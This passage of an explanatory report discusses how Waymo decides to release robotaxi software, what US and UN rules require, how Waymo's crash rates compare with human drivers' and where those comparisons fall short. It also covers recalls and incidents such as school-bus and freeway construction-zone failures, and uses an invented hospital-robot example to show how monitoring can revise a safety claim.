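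Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single figure, so Waymo's staff consider the twelve results together in a "qualitative aggregation". No criterion automatically outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

Each method has an owner, who reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether and how to release the version. The board can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities.

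All nine people who wrote the guidelines worked for Waymo, and they published neither the targets nor the level of confidence the board requires. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which should stop anyone from changing them to suit the results, but outsiders can't check this or work out the confidence deficit for any release. A separate team writes the company's safety case and another internal reviewer checks it for bias, so the independent scrutiny the paper describes happens inside the company.

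### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case and keep checking it against experience in use. It sets no numerical limit on residual risk, and companies adopt it voluntarily.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. Such a system must be free of unreasonable risk and must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The UN has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and monitoring in service. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

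US federal law does not require approval before a robotaxi enters service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but none of those standards limits the residual risk of an automated driving system. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that it had started developing performance standards for automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency was also drafting its first major guidance for developers of these vehicles since 2017.

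Federal law requires a recall when a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if the fleet is safe on average. The federal check on a robotaxi's residual risk therefore comes mostly after release, when the company has a record to examine. States can add their own conditions. California requires permits for testing and deployment. In April 2026 it adopted rules that strengthened its oversight and enforcement, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

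### The crash record

Waymo has the largest public record because it publishes its driverless mileage. Three analyses compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Serious injury or worse | 39% to 99% fewer |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
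| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Insurance Institute study, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 68% fewer |

The peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), has a wide 95% interval for serious injuries because very few such crashes occurred. The evidence was stronger for more common outcomes. For example, crashes between vehicles at intersections that injured someone were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo than for human drivers.

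Waymo's more recent figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this category only when it can confirm the injury from a police report, so the count of 3 may be too low. With five more crashes, the reduction would still be 86%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, carried out the independent study. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers made the two sets of crashes comparable by first removing duplicates from the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and excluding incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable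 person would have reported each remaining crash to the police.

Of 736 crashes, about 22% met that criterion, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. TechSpot gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but service there began only in 2024 and the sample was small.

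With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, accounting only for chance. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds uncertainty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to almost the same crashes, and it counted 26.8% of them instead of 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless total rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61%. The overall reduction would remain, but a smaller city-level reduction, such as San Francisco's 35%, is less certain.

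### Problems with the human benchmark

Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS, whereas companies have strong reasons to report everything the rules cover. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities, so a national correction could be wrong for any one of them.

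Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt, but Jang found nobody inside the vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes he examined, compared with 66% of the human ones. When he included only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

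Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in crashes, although they can still make the injury figures look better.

Using tows to measure severity can make robotaxis look worse, because companies often tow a vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, even after minor damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. When he counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. No serious reversing accidents remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

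The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang thinks the model followed the companies' wording. People who read the same descriptions could make the same mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that the IIHS researchers consider having people read the descriptions unsustainable as fleets grow.

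None of the three analyses covers driverless travel on freeways. They also compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. That comparison suits a test of positive risk balance, but it is weaker evidence of whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash. Readers can't use the analyses to rank companies, because Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage.

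### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

If none of Waymo's crashes had killed anyone, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the rate of 1.09 for American drivers in the RAND study.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately but counts them among the 3 crashes with a serious injury or death. The number of fatal crashes is therefore between 0 and 3, unless some of the unconfirmed cases were also fatal.

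| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to support 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 711 million |

At human drivers' death rate, a fleet would average about three deaths over this distance. A count between 0 and 3 could therefore come from either a fleet as deadly as human drivers or one several times safer. Waymo likewise says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

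The comparison is rough in other ways. The human figure is a count of deaths, while the table lists crashes, and one crash can kill several people. The national average also includes freeways and rural roads, whereas Waymo's miles were on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Those miles were driven with many versions of the software, so the bound applies to a mixture of past versions and may not hold for the current one.

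The large fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths. Estimating how many fewer would require assuming that the same proportion of serious crashes are fatal for robotaxis as for human drivers, and 3 crashes are too few to test that assumption.

### What the crash rates missed

A robotaxi can endanger people without hitting anything. In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power in San Francisco, and nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles stopped for at least two minutes. People had to move more than 60 of them by hand, and an emergency dispatcher who called Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold. These figures come from The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites TechCrunch, so they deserve some caution.

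The blackout had a shared cause, as a fleet-wide compromise would, so millions of ordinary miles provide little evidence about such events. The hospital's figures have the same gap. If a power cut stopped all 50 robots in front of the lifts while staff were rushing to a patient, the hospital's count of harmful collisions would stay at zero.

Some failures continued after an attempted repair. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle, according to The Straits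 Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo's cars also drove into construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened six times near Phoenix in April 2026, and that on 18 May seven more cars drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the agency that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

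InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. The company then recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall notice.

The problem continued after the June update. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways because the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls that month. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The company knew of no collisions or injuries caused by its cars entering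 those lanes. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something had briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The administrator called this a "functional insufficiency", the kind of shortcoming that ISO 21448 covers, and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that an officer had moved a Waymo the previous month because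 it was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in the robotaxi's crash record.

These events are consistent with the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on surface streets, but they support Koopman's point that regulators and companies may need to act on a dangerous pattern even when the average is good. Waymo's criteria already covered improper stops, traffic law and problems in service. Without the targets and results, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's predictions were wrong, its targets allowed for events like these, or nobody had tested the right conditions.

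### Using monitoring to revise the claim

Monitoring is most useful if the hospital decides before release what would count against its claim. If its robots meet the target of 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions, there is still an 18% chance of at least one such collision in the first 20,000 missions, but only a 1.8% chance of two or more. The hospital might therefore investigate after one and withdraw the claim after two. It should also fix the number of checks in advance, because frequent checks make it more likely that robots that meet the target will fail one by chance.

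The hospital can get an answer much sooner from warning signs. In our example, which uses invented figures, it could tolerate one fast turn at a blind corner per 1,000 missions, or an average of 5 in 5,000. Suppose it records 12 in the first 5,000 missions. A robot within the limit would make that many at most 0.5% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to stop and find the cause, although it would probably not yet have seen an injury.

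The claim may also need to change even when no robot has done anything wrong. The second hospital's bound of 18 relies on a shift factor of 3. If the robots' logs show that patients on crutches are five times as common there as at the first hospital, the same calculation gives about 31. The hospital would then have to raise its bound or keep the robots away from some of those patients until it had tested the robots further.

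Monitoring can also uncover a kind of harm that the claim leaves out. After a robot blocks an emergency team, the hospital has to add delayed care to the harms it considers, look for other ways the robots might cause it, and set a separate limit for it, because adjusting the collision rate wouldn't correct the claim. The freeway closures called for a narrower operational design domain, and Waymo narrowed its domain by stopping freeway service.

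After a repair, a company needs new evidence that the repair worked. In an invented example, a car wrongly passes 1 in every 1,000 school buses it meets, and the company claims that an update has made this ten times rarer. The company would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to support that claim with 95% confidence. Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many school buses the cars met, and schools were closed for part of that time. Violations that nobody recorded would also not have led to citations.

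Good results should change the claim too. If the second hospital's robots completed 100,000 missions in its own corridors without a harmful collision, the rule of three would give a bound of 3 per 100,000 without a shift factor. Those missions would take four months at the planned rate of 300,000 a year. The hospital could then replace the 18 in its statement with 3, if the software hadn't changed and the robots still kept off the glass walkway.
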